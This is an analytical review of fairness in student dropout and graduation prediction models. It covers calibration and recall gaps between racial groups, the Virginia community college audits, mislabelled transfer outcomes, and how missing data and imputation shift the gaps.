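In the example with groups A and B, the recall gap came from where the common cutoff fell. If the university also flagged 15 of the 30 students in group A who score 0.6, dropout recall would be 65% in both groups, and graduate recall would be 78% in group A and 79% in group B.

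Calibration can distinguish a recall gap caused by different graduation rates from one caused by scores that are too low for one group, but matching cannot, because a lower cutoff for that group removes the gap in both cases. In the national data, a calibration check would show whether, for example, Hispanic students with a score of 0.45 graduate more often than white students with the same score. Bird and colleagues found that the amount of bias in their community college models varied with the level of predicted risk, so analysts should check calibration near the cutoff as well as on average.

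Calibration is not enough either. Suppose the model in the first example could no longer tell apart the group B students who score 0.3 and those who score 0.6. It would give all 70 a score of 0.43, which is calibrated because 30 of them graduate. All 70 would get a flag, and graduate recall in group B would fall from 79% to 47%. The problem would show up in the AUC, which would drop from 0.78 to 0.70. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks refused loans to whole neighborhoods. A lender that scores applicants only by zip code can be perfectly calibrated and still turn away many reliable borrowers. A university could make the same mistake by using the average results of a student's high school instead of the student's own grades.

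A difference in AUC between groups depends on the range of students in each group as well as on the quality of their records, so Corbett-Davies and Goel consider it a reasonable but imperfect measure.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a related check that does not require separate cutoffs. The analyst reweights the whole student population so that its scores have the same distribution as one group's, then compares recall between the two. If the recall gap disappears, the difference in score distributions explains it. In the example, reweighting group A's students to match group B's scores would give group A a graduate recall of 79%, the same as group B's.

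The analyst can also match on the inputs instead of the scores. When Pfohl and colleagues did this for two prediction tasks using US census data, differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial groups for income than for enrollment in public health insurance. They warn that matching on inputs removes the difference between groups, however poorly the model fits, if the model does not use group membership and people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in every group.

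Comparing the share of a group predicted to graduate with the share that does is easier than measuring recall, but it is not a substitute. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) found in hospital data that models were less accurate for groups where these two shares were further apart. In the national student data, the shares differ by 16 points for Asian students and 2 points for Hispanic students, yet accuracy is 76% for both. The shares can also differ widely when the score is perfectly calibrated, as in the first example, where the model predicts that 80% of group A will graduate and 69% do.

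Neither graduation audit reports all three comparisons. Anderson and colleagues come closest, because they report AUCs by group. With logistic regression, graduate recall was about five points lower for Hispanic students than for white students. Graduation rates and AUCs were both similar, so different base rates and less informative records are unlikely causes. The best remaining explanation is that the model scored Hispanic students too low, unless the gap was due to chance.

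### Is a gap caused by graduation rates unfair?

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that people with similar risk should get similar treatment, and that a single cutoff on the most accurate scores available usually achieves this. They think equal error rates are the wrong goal. Matching an error rate across groups A and B meant flagging half of group A's students with a score of 0.6 and none of group B's, although all of these students had the same chance of graduating. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness.

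They argue for a single cutoff assuming that a mistake is equally harmful whoever it affects. They accept that different cutoffs can be right when the harm differs or when there is too little money to help everyone. They also mention that a diverse student body may benefit all students, which could justify different standards in education.

*Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022), by contrast, supports equal error rates for predictions about students. One reason for equal error rates, from Kleinberg and colleagues, is that if people in two groups have the same outcome but one group gets worse scores, its members have done nothing to deserve those scores. By this reasoning, a Black student who graduates should not have been more likely to be flagged than a white student who graduates.

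Gándara and colleagues object that graduation rates reflect unequal conditions. They point to segregated and underfunded schools, the sorting of pupils into lower tracks, teachers' racial bias, and barriers to wealth that make college harder to afford. Training a model on past outcomes builds the effects of these conditions into its predictions about future students. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to differences in base rates. But they argue that calling an algorithm unfair for accurately describing existing patterns is misleading, and that changing the scores would not necessarily improve policy.

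Both arguments can be correct, because one concerns the accuracy of the scores and the other concerns the conditions they measure. Calibration shows that students with the same score have the same chances, but neither calibration nor equal error rates show that those chances are fair. McConvey and colleagues draw on philosophers who argue that equal errors do not amount to justice when the surrounding institutions are unjust.

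The consequences of the gap depend on what a flag does. Chouldechova shows that when a flag carries a fixed penalty, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the penalty multiplied by the difference in their flag rates. In the first example, the model flags 9% of group A's graduates and 21% of group B's. If a flag brings two hours of advising, group B's graduates receive on average about a quarter of an hour more advising than group A's. If a flag keeps a student out of a major, it excludes 12 more of every 100 graduates in group B than in group A.

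A university may be able to change the base rates themselves. At the European university, the computer engineering school reorganized its first year so that students took their first programming course in the first trimester. The dropout rate was 46% under the old plan and 35% under the new one. Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues attribute the decrease to the reorganization, but the two plans covered different students, and other things may also have changed.

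## Whether student records predict some groups' outcomes less well

When a model performs worse for one group, researchers often blame poor data. Poor data can mean four different problems, and each needs a different fix.

| Fault | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few students from the group in the training data | The algorithm mostly learns the majority's patterns | Train again with equal numbers |
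| Short histories | The model knows little about new students, and the group has more of them | Compare new students with returning ones |
| Inputs that carry less information for the group | Grades or credits separate its graduates from its leavers less clearly | Train a model on each group and compare how well they fit |
| Wrongly recorded outcomes | Students who succeeded count as failures | Look for degrees earned elsewhere |

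Bird and colleagues tested the first three in Virginia's statewide community college system. They published the full results as a working paper in 2023 and a journal version in 2025.

### Two models from Virginia

The course model predicts whether a student will earn an A, B or C in a course. A D, an F or a withdrawal counts as failure. The researchers trained it on 4,414,694 course enrollments from spring 2014 to fall 2018 and tested it on 754,209 from 2019.

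The degree model predicts whether a student will earn a degree or certificate from a Virginia community college within six years. The researchers trained it on data from 323,182 students who first enrolled between summer 2007 and spring 2012, and tested it on data from the 62,618 who first enrolled the following year. A college would use such a model on current students, many of whom have been there for only a term or two, so the researchers randomly shortened the older records to match the lengths of records for students enrolled in 2019.

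Both models are logistic regressions with nearly 300 inputs, and neither base version uses race. Each model flags every student who scores below the average success rate in the training data, which is 75.4% for courses and 34.0% for degrees.

| | Courses, white | Courses, Black | Degrees, white | Degrees, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 79.8% | 69.4% | 39.2% | 22.4% |
| AUC | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.893 | 0.880 |
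| Recall for students who did not succeed | 52.4% | 60.3% | 84.1% | 91.4% |
| Flags that were right | 49.3% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 89.9% |
| Share of all students flagged | 21% | 33% | 59% | 79% |
| Recall for students who succeeded | 86% | 79% | 80% | 64% |

The last two rows follow from the others. If p is the share of a group that succeeds, t the recall for students who do not, and q the share of flags that are right, then

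share flagged = (1 − p)t/q

recall for students who succeed = 1 − (1 − p)t(1 − q)/(pq).

Bird and colleagues write that recall for unsuccessful students was 15.1% higher for Black students in the course model and 8.7% higher in the degree model. These are relative differences, equal to 7.9 and 7.3 percentage points. The AUC differences of 3% and 1.5% are also relative, equal to 0.024 and 0.013. They are small, but with this many students they are not due to chance. A random forest produced AUC differences of about the same size.

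Graduate recall in the degree model was about 16 points lower for Black students than for white students, a wider gap than in the national sample (7 points) or the random forest for six-year graduation (12 points). But the cutoff used here flags 79% of Black students and 59% of white students, far more than advisers could meet with, so cutoffs that flag fewer students matter more in practice.

The AUCs help show how much of these gaps comes from weaker prediction. The calculation assumes, as in the previous section, that the evidence follows bell curves. Using the AUCs in the table, it reproduces each group's recall for successful students to within three points.

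If the course model found 60% of unsuccessful students in both groups, its recall for successful students would be about 82% for white students and 79% for Black students. If the degree model found 91% of non-completers in both groups, its recall for graduates would be about 65% for white students and 62% for Black students. Weaker prediction for Black students therefore accounts for three or four points of each recall gap, which is 8 points in the course model and 16 in the degree model. Most of the rest comes from applying one cutoff to groups with different success rates.

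### Higher recall, less help

Earlier audits, including those by Anderson and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, found that models wrongly flagged more minority students. The Virginia models also seem to underestimate Black students' chances of success when judged by the same measures. Bird and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because they compared students with similar scores. Among students in the lowest 30% of course scores, 53.8% of white students and 47.2% of Black students succeeded.

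An invented example shows how both findings can be true. The model scores 100 white and 100 Black students and flags everyone who scores 0.6.

| Score | White students | Of whom fail | Black students | Of whom fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (flagged) | 20 | 7 (35%) | 40 | 18 (45%) |
| 0.7 | 20 | 5 (25%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| 0.9 | 60 | 5 (8%) | 40 | 5 (13%) |
| Total | 100 | 17 | 100 | 31 |

The model flags 18 of the 31 Black students who fail (58%) and only 7 of the 17 white students who fail (41%). Recall is higher for Black students because twice as many Black students as white students have a low score. The model does not flag the 20 Black students who score 0.7, although 40% of them fail, compared with only 35% of the white students it flags. A college that wanted to help the students at greatest risk would flag those 20 Black students instead of the white students.

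Bird and colleagues measured the problem by simulating such swaps. They started with a list of everyone who scored below a chosen cutoff. If the Black students on the list succeeded less often than the white students on it, the simulation added the next Black student above the cutoff and removed the highest-scoring white student below it, repeating this until the two success rates were equal. When the list started as the lowest tenth of course scores, the swaps increased the number of Black students on it by 23.3% and reduced the number of white students by 14%. The share of all Black students on the list rose from 14.1% to 17.3%. The method needs the final outcomes, so a college can't use it to correct a list in advance.

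In the degree model, the simulation added 4.4% more Black students when the list covered the lower half of scores, and the percentage increase was nearly four times as large when it covered the lowest tenth. In the 2025 journal version, Bird and colleagues put that ratio at more than five. They report the reverse for the course model, with more bias in the lower half than in the lowest tenth.

The simulation's weakness is that it compares the average success of everyone selected instead of students right at the cutoff, so even perfectly calibrated scores can fail the comparison. In the first example of the previous section, students with the same score graduate equally often in groups A and B. If a university flagged everyone who scored 0.3 or 0.6, however, 48% of the flagged students in group A would graduate and 43% of those in group B. The simulation would count this gap as bias, although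 it arises because more of group B's students score 0.3.

The bias in the course model is real, since white students succeeded more often than Black students in nearly every narrow band of scores. The evidence of bias in the degree model is weaker. Its scores looked fairly well calibrated in the lower and middle bands, and in the lowest 30% of scores, 4.1% of white students and 3.4% of Black students succeeded. Well over a tenth of Black students were in the lowest tenth of scores, so some of the measured bias there may come from where students' scores cluster.

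Bird and colleagues' results show that the models overestimate Black students' performance at the cutoff, although they write in their discussion that the models underestimate it. Scores that are too high keep some Black students who need help off the list.

### Training on more Black students

A model trained mostly on white students might fit Black students badly. To test this, Bird and colleagues removed non-Black students from the training data until the two groups were the same size. The bias hardly changed in the course model. In the degree model, it grew for the lowest scores and stayed about the same at higher cutoffs. Repeating Black students' records or giving them more weight also made little difference.

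This fits the results of the physics models trained on one subgroup, and it also holds outside education. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that removed increasing shares of the disadvantaged group from the training data, up to the whole group. The gap in recall between groups stayed roughly constant in every dataset and shrank slightly in two. In one dataset, the disadvantaged group made up nearly half of the training data, and removing its records lowered recall a little for both groups.

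The likely reason is that the main inputs work similarly for all groups, which is also the explanation Anderson and colleagues gave for their graduation models. The Virginia models also had data on many Black students. Judging by the standard errors, there were about 16,000 in the test data for the degree model alone. The result may not hold at a place like the European computer engineering school, where women were 9% of only 667 students.

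### Different courses and programs

Black and white students could also differ in what they study, in which case success would mean something different for each group, since a welding certificate and a liberal arts degree make different demands. Black students in Virginia were more likely to take courses with high success rates, but also more likely to enter degree programs with low success rates.

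Bird and colleagues trained separate models for the five most popular courses and the five most popular programs. Most of the course models were slightly more biased than the general model. The program models weren't consistently better, though the one for the associate degree in science had almost no bias. Separate models for the five largest colleges didn't help either. The difference in success rates between Black and white students was about the same whether or not the researchers compared students within the same course or program.

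One of the five courses, ENG112, had much less bias than the others, even in the general model. Few students take it in their first term because they must normally pass another English course before it.

### Short histories

The course model's inputs for a returning student include the grade average, credits earned, withdrawals, whether grades are rising or falling, and past results in the same subject. For a first-term student, its only inputs are age, the program and course load, and features of the course and the instructor. The Virginia records did not include high school transcripts, so the model could not use the grades that universities often rely on for new students.

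Black students are less likely to stay enrolled, so a larger share of them have short records. In relative terms, they were 17% more likely than white students to have been enrolled for only one term in the course model's test data, and 25% more likely in the degree model's test data.

When Bird and colleagues tested new and returning students separately, the bias was more than twice as large among new students. Training separate models for new and returning students reduced the bias, mostly by a modest amount. New students' short histories therefore explain part of the bias, but some remains among returning students.

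The finding also suggests that waiting a term before ranking students could help, because the college would have more data, although many of the students who leave will already have gone. *Examining Algorithmic Fairness for First-Term College Grade Prediction Models*, a 2023 study from Japan, deals with this choice between helping early and predicting fairly. In it, Yanagiura, Yano and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which the Virginia team added data from course websites, which improved predictions for first-year students. For students in their first term, a model using only the website data beat one using only the college's own records, while for students with a college history the college's records were much better. However, a more accurate model for new students isn't necessarily fairer, and the overall improvement does not show whether the gap between Black and white students narrowed.

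### Inputs that say less about some students

The third fault is harder to test for because a group's records can be long and complete and still predict its outcomes poorly. Bird and colleagues tested for it in two ways.

The researchers first added race to the models, either as an input or by training separate models for Black and white students. In the course model, both changes reduced the bias, especially among the students with the lowest scores. The coefficient for being Black was −0.3, which multiplies the odds of success by 0.74. For a student with a 75% chance of success, that lowers the prediction to 69%. The unadjusted model had therefore overestimated the chances of Black students who had the same records as white students. Something missing from the records must be related to both race and passing.

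In the degree model, the coefficient was only −0.03 and not statistically significant. Adding race made the bias slightly worse, and using separate models for each group made it much worse at most cutoffs. Bird and colleagues think this is partly because each separate model puts exactly 10% of its own group in its lowest tenth, while the general model puts far more than 10% of Black students there. If so, the separate models looked worse partly because they changed which students were in the lowest tenth.

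Neither change affected the AUCs, which stayed about 3% and 1.5% lower for Black students. Race shifted a whole group's scores up or down but did not help the model distinguish Black students with better prospects from those with worse ones.

The separate course models for Black and white students shared eight of their ten most important inputs, and the two degree models shared nine. However, age ranked second in the course model for white students and tenth in the one for Black students, and the weight on college credits earned was more than twice as large for white students.

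The researchers then checked how well each group's own model fitted the students it was trained on. If a group's inputs carry less information about the outcome, even a model trained only on that group should fit worse.

| | Courses, white | Courses, Black | Degrees, white | Degrees, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC in the training data | 0.798 | 0.780 | 0.885 | 0.860 |
| Efron's R² | 0.209 | 0.216 | 0.446 | 0.362 |
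| McFadden's adjusted R² | 0.438 | 0.231 | 0.604 | 0.424 |

Both R² measures show how much a model improves on predicting the average for everyone. All three measures agree for degrees, so the inputs are probably less useful for predicting which Black students will finish. The evidence for courses is mixed. The AUCs are close, Efron's measure is slightly higher for Black students, and only McFadden's shows a large gap. Bird and colleagues conclude that any large improvement would require data beyond the college's existing records, such as high school transcripts or surveys of new students.

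*Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) suggests one thing that might be missing. Administrative records mostly describe academic performance and contain little about students' social life at college. In this study, grades and passed courses predicted dropout better for students in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. In other subjects, the number of terms enrolled, majors and school affiliations made it easier to identify students who left. Whether students from traditionally disadvantaged groups drop out may also depend more on their grades. This would make grades more informative about them, so the lack of information in Virginia need not apply everywhere.

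### Whether more data make predictions fairer

Three studies tested whether collecting more data helps when records contain too little information about some students. In two of them, the extra data did not close the gap.

Yanagiura and colleagues studied 2,457 students who entered a private university in a Japanese city in 2016 or 2017. They predicted which students would have a first-term grade average below 2.0, a group that made up 19.1% of the students. One model used only what the university knew at enrollment or soon after, including high school grades, test scores, gender and type of admission. Another added 33 scores from a test of abilities such as teamwork, planning and coping with stress, which students took in their first weeks.

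The university does not record race, family income or whether a student's parents went to college. The researchers therefore called students "at risk" if they had at least two of four characteristics: being male, studying in one department, being admitted for sport or cultural talent, and coming from a low-ranking high school. Of these 315 students, 41.6% had low grades, compared with 15.9% of the others.

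| AUC | At risk | Others | At risk, with skill scores | Others, with skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The skill scores slightly improved most predictions for both groups but barely changed the gap between the groups. They added little because high school grades and test scores were more informative. The at-risk students also had higher average skill scores than the others (2.79 compared with 2.60 out of 5). An athlete may be persistent and good with people but still get low grades because training takes up study time, and the university does not record how much.

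Yanagiura and colleagues conclude that the model is less accurate for at-risk students. They discount the random forest, where the difference is reversed, because its scores were poorly calibrated. But only about 131 at-risk students had low grades, and the study's standard errors are too small because they come from 100 tests on the same students. A 95% interval based on the number of students runs from about −0.03 to 0.11 for the 0.04 difference in the logistic regression, so that difference could be due to chance.

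In the calibration results, more of the at-risk students with low predicted risk got low grades than the model predicted. The skill scores did not correct this underestimate. The university would probably overlook these students, because little in their records apart from their group gave cause for concern. Results for the at-risk group also don't measure how well the model works for women, because being male is one of the four characteristics that define the group and men got low grades almost three times as often as women (28.3% against 10.3%).

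A 2020 study by Renzhe Yu, Qiujie Li and others compared three kinds of data on 2,093 students in ten online science courses at a large American university. The models predicted whether a student would finish above the class median, either in the course or in grade average over the following year. For course grades, models using the university's records were 62% accurate, those using clicks on the course website 60%, and those using surveys of study habits and confidence 53%. Guessing would have been 51% accurate. Models using both records and clicks reached 67%.

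The choice of data can determine which groups a model gets wrong and whether it overestimates or underestimates them. Models using the university's records underestimated more of the successful students from underrepresented minorities, low-income families and families without a college graduate. Models using only clicks did this to fewer groups, but they overestimated more of the women who finished below the median. This is probably because clicks contain no direct information about a student's background, so two students with similar study patterns get similar predictions even if one is less likely to succeed for reasons outside the course. Combining the data improved accuracy but only slightly reduced the bias from the university's records.

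*Beyond Parents?* (Garcia-Bernardo, Jaspers and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found a group that did gain. It used Dutch population registers to follow 188,011 children who were 11 or 12 in 2010, and predicted who would have completed university by age 24 or 25 from information about their parents, grandparents, household, classmates and neighbors. It compared logistic regression, the more flexible gradient boosting, and a graph neural network, which works directly on the links between people instead of on averages for a school or neighborhood.

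The Matthews correlation coefficient is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. For all children, the network model reached 0.348 on this measure, only about 0.02 more than the logistic regression. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 247 more of the 37,603 children in the test data. Other information improved predictions little once a model had the parents' education and income.

The gain was larger for children whose father had died or did not appear in the registers, about 5% of the total. Their coefficient rose from 0.17 with logistic regression to 0.21 with gradient boosting and 0.25 with the network model. Half of this gain came from using the same table of inputs more flexibly, and half from using the individual links between people. Most of the gain was among girls, and among children whose mothers had less education. Children without a registered mother showed no comparable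 gain.

Even the best model predicted less well for children without a registered father than for children in general. The coefficient combines all four cells of the confusion matrix, so it can't show whether the model found more of the girls who would graduate or more of those who would not. The predictions also start 13 years before the outcome and rely on data that few universities could obtain. The results show that a simple model can miss patterns in one group that a flexible one finds, but they don't give a university a method it can use directly to close its recall gaps.

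### Successes that count as failures

All of these comparisons assume that the recorded outcome is correct. The Virginia degree model predicts whether a student earns a credential from one of the state's community colleges. It counts students who transfer to a university and earn a bachelor's degree there as failures if they did not first complete a community college degree. The same thing happens at the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied.

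Such errors can create a recall gap between groups even if the model works equally well for both. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 students whom a college records as not graduating. In group A, 30 of them transferred and graduated elsewhere, compared with 10 in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the students who left higher education and 20% of those who graduated elsewhere.

| | Group A | Group B |
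|---|---|---|
| Really left, and flagged | 56 of 70 | 72 of 90 |
| Graduated elsewhere, and flagged | 6 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Dropout recall as recorded | 62% | 74% |
| Dropout recall with correct outcomes | 80% | 80% |

The recorded figures show a 12-point gap that does not exist. The error can also affect training. The degree model's inputs include whether a student has enrolled at another college since entering. If few students who leave for another college return for a community college credential, the algorithm may learn to treat a successful transfer as a warning sign. It would then flag strong students, and these flags would be scored as correct against the records.

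Bird and colleagues argue that their data contain the actual outcome of interest and not a proxy for it. That is right for a college that wants to know who will earn its own credentials, but the outcome is a proxy for a student whose goal is a bachelor's degree. If white and Black students transfer before finishing at different rates, this definition of the outcome could explain part of the 7-point gap in recall for non-completers. The researchers could test this with their National Student Clearinghouse records, which show degrees earned at other institutions.

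Correcting the outcome requires deciding what counts as success. *Students Success Modeling* (2023) sorts students into four outcomes: graduated, dropped out, transferred and graduated, and transferred with no record of graduating. It compares several ways of merging them. In one version, every transfer counts as a dropout, even if the student later graduated. In another, students who transferred and graduated count as graduates, and only the remaining transfers count as dropouts.

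Students who transfer and graduate from another college may not have earned the degree they started. *Decoding the Alphabet Soup of Degrees in the United States* (2023) cites a 2012 report in which 14.4% of transfer students completed a shorter program or a lower degree than the one they had first entered. A university that counts them as graduates will report a higher graduation rate, and a model trained on that outcome will not flag students like them.

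## What missing data and imputation do to the gaps

Some student records are missing inputs that the model uses, so an analyst has to decide how the model handles the blanks. Researchers have used data from a national survey to test whether blanks, and the way analysts treat them, change the recall gaps between demographic groups such as Black and white students. They have hardly measured whether recall is lower for students whose own records have blanks, whatever group they belong to.

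### Who has incomplete records

New students have the shortest records. First-term students have no college grades, and a transfer student's earlier grades may be in another college's database. Applicants to colleges that do not require test scores can leave them out, and those with low scores have the most reason to. Other data are missing because the university never asked for them or the student skipped the question.

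Some groups skip more questions than others. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, counted the missing answers in the High School Longitudinal Study of 2009, which followed more than 23,000 American ninth-graders and surveyed their parents. The data come from school pupils, but universities use some of the same inputs, including parents' education.

| Share of records with a blank | White and Asian | URM | Boys | Girls |
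|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the student identifies with math | 4.8% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Confidence in math | 14.0% | 20.1% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Plans to take advanced calculus | 7.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% | 12.1% |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 27.5% |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 43.4% |

Jeong and colleagues attribute the 15-point difference in the last row to the larger share of URM children in single-parent families. For such a child the blank may be the correct answer, and a method that fills it in makes up data about a second parent. In the first row, boys and girls both have more blanks than either racial category, probably because pupils with no recorded race, who are counted in the columns by sex but left out of every racial comparison, often skipped those questions.

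Students also leave exam questions blank. Paul, Webb and Chessey (2026), in *Missing Data on Physics Exams*, studied 108 classes from 1997 to 2014 in two introductory physics courses at one American university. They kept only questions on which a zero almost always meant the student had written nothing. In the table, "marginalized groups" means Black, Native American, Latino and Pacific Islander students.

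| Answers left blank in a term (first course) | None | One or two | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation students from marginalized groups | 54.3% | 31.6% | 14.1% |
| Other students from marginalized groups | 62.3% | 29.0% | 9.6% |
| Other first-generation students | 62.6% | 29.4% | 8.0% |
| Students in neither category | 68.5% | 25.8% | 5.7% |

Women and men left the same number of questions blank. The team had reported a small gender difference in 2018, but it came from questions that appear to be true/false, where a zero meant a wrong answer rather than a blank.

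Paul and colleagues argue that instructors should treat these blanks as missing data, not as proof that a student knew nothing. Among students who averaged at least a middle B on the questions they did answer, first-generation students from marginalized groups left about twice as many blanks as students in neither category. The share of students who left at least one blank during the term was below 10% in 11 classes and above 74% in 11 others, although the courses differed only in their teachers and exams.

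Their other evidence is weaker. Leaving a blank in the first course barely predicted leaving one in the second (a correlation of 0.11). But most students leave at most two blanks, so a term's exams measure the habit poorly, and the correlation would be low even if some students were more prone to it. Students with more blanks also earned fewer A grades on the rest of the exam (a correlation of −0.31), so some blanks probably reflect a lack of knowledge.

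The blanks matter for prediction because they count toward grades. Among students with the same share of A answers, those who left a blank had a course grade 0.09 points lower in classes graded on a four-point scale, and 0.31 points lower in classes graded on percentages, where a zero pulls the average down further. That grade then enters a dropout model as a complete value, so no imputation method will correct it.

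Other blanks depend on when a student enrolled. In *Free Tuition, Stratified Pipelines*, Paz (2025) examined the records of 24,133 students who entered an engineering and science faculty in Argentina between 1980 and 2019. The type of secondary school was missing for 98.1% of students who entered in the 1980s, 78.0% in the 1990s, 32.4% in the 2000s and 0.06% in the 2010s. Paz used the decade of entry, the degree program and the student's province to predict whether school type was missing, with 99.7% accuracy. Most of that accuracy probably comes from the province, which is missing in almost the same number of records (10,418, compared with 10,469 for school type). A dropout model trained on several decades of such data could learn to treat a blank as a sign that the student entered long ago, which wouldn't help an adviser assess a student who enters today.

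### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Let M = 1 if the value is missing and M = 0 if the university has it.

- **Missing completely at random:** M is independent of everything about the student. An office loses every twentieth transcript, for example.
- **Missing at random:** M depends only on values that the university has. Transfer students lack earlier grades, and the university knows who transferred.
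- **Missing not at random:** M depends on the missing value itself, even after taking the rest of the record into account. Applicants withhold test scores because the scores are low.

When values are missing completely at random, deleting incomplete records only makes the sample smaller. When they are missing at random, analysts can in principle estimate them from the rest of the record. When they are missing not at random, estimates based on students who reported a value are biased for those who didn't, and analysts cannot determine the size of that bias from the data alone.

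The kind of missingness can differ between a group and the whole student body. Jeong and colleagues prove this with two small examples. In one, groups A and B are the same size, and a trait, such as having failed a course, applies to 10% of A and 90% of B. The university lacks this information for 10% of A and 90% of B. The blanks are completely random within each group but not across the university, where 50% of all students have failed a course, compared with 82% of those with a blank.

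The other example is the reverse. In group A, the information on whether a student has failed a course is missing for 80% of those who never failed one and 40% of those who did. In group B, it is missing for 20% and 60%. Within each group, the blanks depend on the missing value. Over both groups together, the information is missing for exactly half of the students who failed a course and half of those who didn't, so a statistical test on the whole student body would not detect the dependence.

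### What each treatment does to a student

Suppose a model calculates the log-odds of graduating as 0.5 + g + t, where g is a student's high school grades and t is their test score, both in standard deviations from the average. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of graduating to the chance of leaving, so a 50% cutoff corresponds to log-odds of zero. Maya has weak grades (−1.0) and a strong test score (1.2). Tom has slightly above-average grades (0.2) and a poor test score (−1.5). Neither submitted their test score.

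| Predicted chance of graduating | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| With the real test score | 67% | 31% (flagged) |
| Mean filling | 38% (flagged) | 67% |
| Nearest neighbors | 27% (flagged) | 69% |
| Multiple imputation, average of five versions | 29% (flagged) | 67% |
| Deletion | no prediction | no prediction |

**Mean filling** replaces each missing score with the average, here zero. This lowers Maya's estimated chance by 29 points and raises Tom's by 36, moving both across the cutoff. Maya's mistaken flag lowers graduate recall if she graduates, and the lack of a flag for Tom lowers dropout recall if he leaves.

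**Nearest-neighbor imputation** finds the students whose other values are most similar and fills in the average of their values for the missing measure. If test scores tend to be half as far from the average as grades, Maya gets −0.5 and Tom gets 0.1. This is more accurate than mean filling for most students, but less accurate for Maya because her score is unusual for someone with her grades. It would also be less accurate for any group whose members tend to do better on one measure than their other values suggest.

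**Multiple imputation** fills each blank several times with different plausible values and combines the results. For Maya, the table uses scores between −1.6 and 0.6, which give chances of graduating between 11% and 52%. The average is little better than the nearest-neighbor figure, but the range shows that her record is not enough to decide whether to flag her. The university loses that information if it keeps only the average.

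**Missing-value indicators** add an input that is 1 when the score is blank and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues used this method for test scores in their dropout models. If past students without a score graduated more often than the model would predict from their filled-in values, the model raises the log-odds of graduating by the same amount for everyone without a score. An increase of 0.6 would lift Maya to 52%, just above the cutoff, and Tom to 79%. This helps Maya, the strong student, but makes the error larger for Tom, the weak one.

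**Trees that accept missing values** don't need imputation. In the version that Jeong and colleagues use, each branch of a decision tree sends every student with a missing value either left or right, whichever predicts better in training. A branch can also separate students with a missing value from those without one. Suppose 40% of students with low scores and 80% of students with high scores graduate. If 70 of 100 students without a score graduated, the tree will normally send them to the high-score side. If 80 of those 100 are white, of whom 61 graduated, and 20 are Black, of whom 9 graduated, the tree still treats all 100 like students with high scores because most of them graduated, and it overestimates the Black students' chances of graduating.

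**Deletion** removes both students. It also changes what the model learns, because training then uses only the kinds of students who have complete records.

### The national survey with and without imputation

Anahideh and colleagues tested how imputation affects racial gaps using the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, the same federal survey that Gándara and colleagues used. Anahideh and the same three colleagues published an expanded version in 2024, *Assessing Disparities in Predictive Modeling Outcomes for College Student Success*.

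They predicted whether students at four-year colleges would earn a bachelor's degree. After discarding records with more than 75% of values missing, they compared deletion with three ways of filling in the missing values: mean or median, nearest neighbors, and multiple imputation. For each method, they trained the same four types of model that Gándara and colleagues used. They filled blanks in the test records using patterns from the training students, as a university would have to do with new students.

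Imputation raised accuracy, slightly more with multiple imputation and nearest neighbors than with mean filling. It also widened the statistical parity gaps for Black and Hispanic students, which are differences in the share of each group predicted to graduate. The gaps varied less between splits because the test sets were larger. Equal opportunity, the measure of graduate recall, barely changed in the 2021 results. The gaps were similar across the three imputation methods. The researchers recommend multiple imputation but warn of a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They conclude that imputation introduces bias when future students resemble past ones.

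The two papers report the same student counts, which suggest a different explanation. Adding the training and test counts shows how many students were removed by deletion.

| | All students | With complete records | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3,650 | 887 | 24% |
| Asian | 617 | 121 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 451 | 92 | 20% |
| Multiracial | 237 | 41 | 17% |
| Black | 566 | 94 | 17% |
| Total | 5,521 | 1,235 | 22% |

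Deleting every student with a blank input removed more than three-quarters of the students, although no single input was blank for more than a third of them. The input with the most blanks was a measure of relations between students and teachers (33%), followed by the amount owed in loans (25%) and the share of white teachers at the student's school (24%). Few students had complete records because 26 inputs each had some blanks. Still, 22% of records were complete, compared with the roughly 8% expected if blanks in different inputs were unrelated, so blanks tend to occur together in the same students' records.

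Nezami and colleagues assume, based on statistical tests and correlations, that values are missing completely at random, though they acknowledge that this can't be proven. Their own counts are inconsistent with the assumption. If missing values were unrelated to race, a difference as large as that between 17% of Black and 24% of white students would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 samples. Deletion is therefore not harmless in these data, and its effect on the results depends on how the removed students differ from those who remain.

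The test-set counts show one possible difference. They include how many students graduated and how many a model predicted would graduate, but neither paper names the model.

| | Deletion: graduated | Deletion: predicted | Imputation: graduated | Imputation: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73% | 83% | 72% | 82% |
| Asian | 77% | 85% | 73% | 88% |
| Hispanic | 76% | 82% | 62% | 71% |
| Black | 68% | 79% | 54% | 68% |

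The share of students predicted to graduate is 4 points lower for Black than for white students when students with missing data are deleted, and 15 points lower when the missing values are imputed. The gap in actual graduation rates grows even more, from 5 points to 18. Hispanic students show the same pattern. Statistical parity compares predicted rates without accounting for actual outcomes, so the predicted gap could have widened because imputation brought back Black and Hispanic students who graduated less often.

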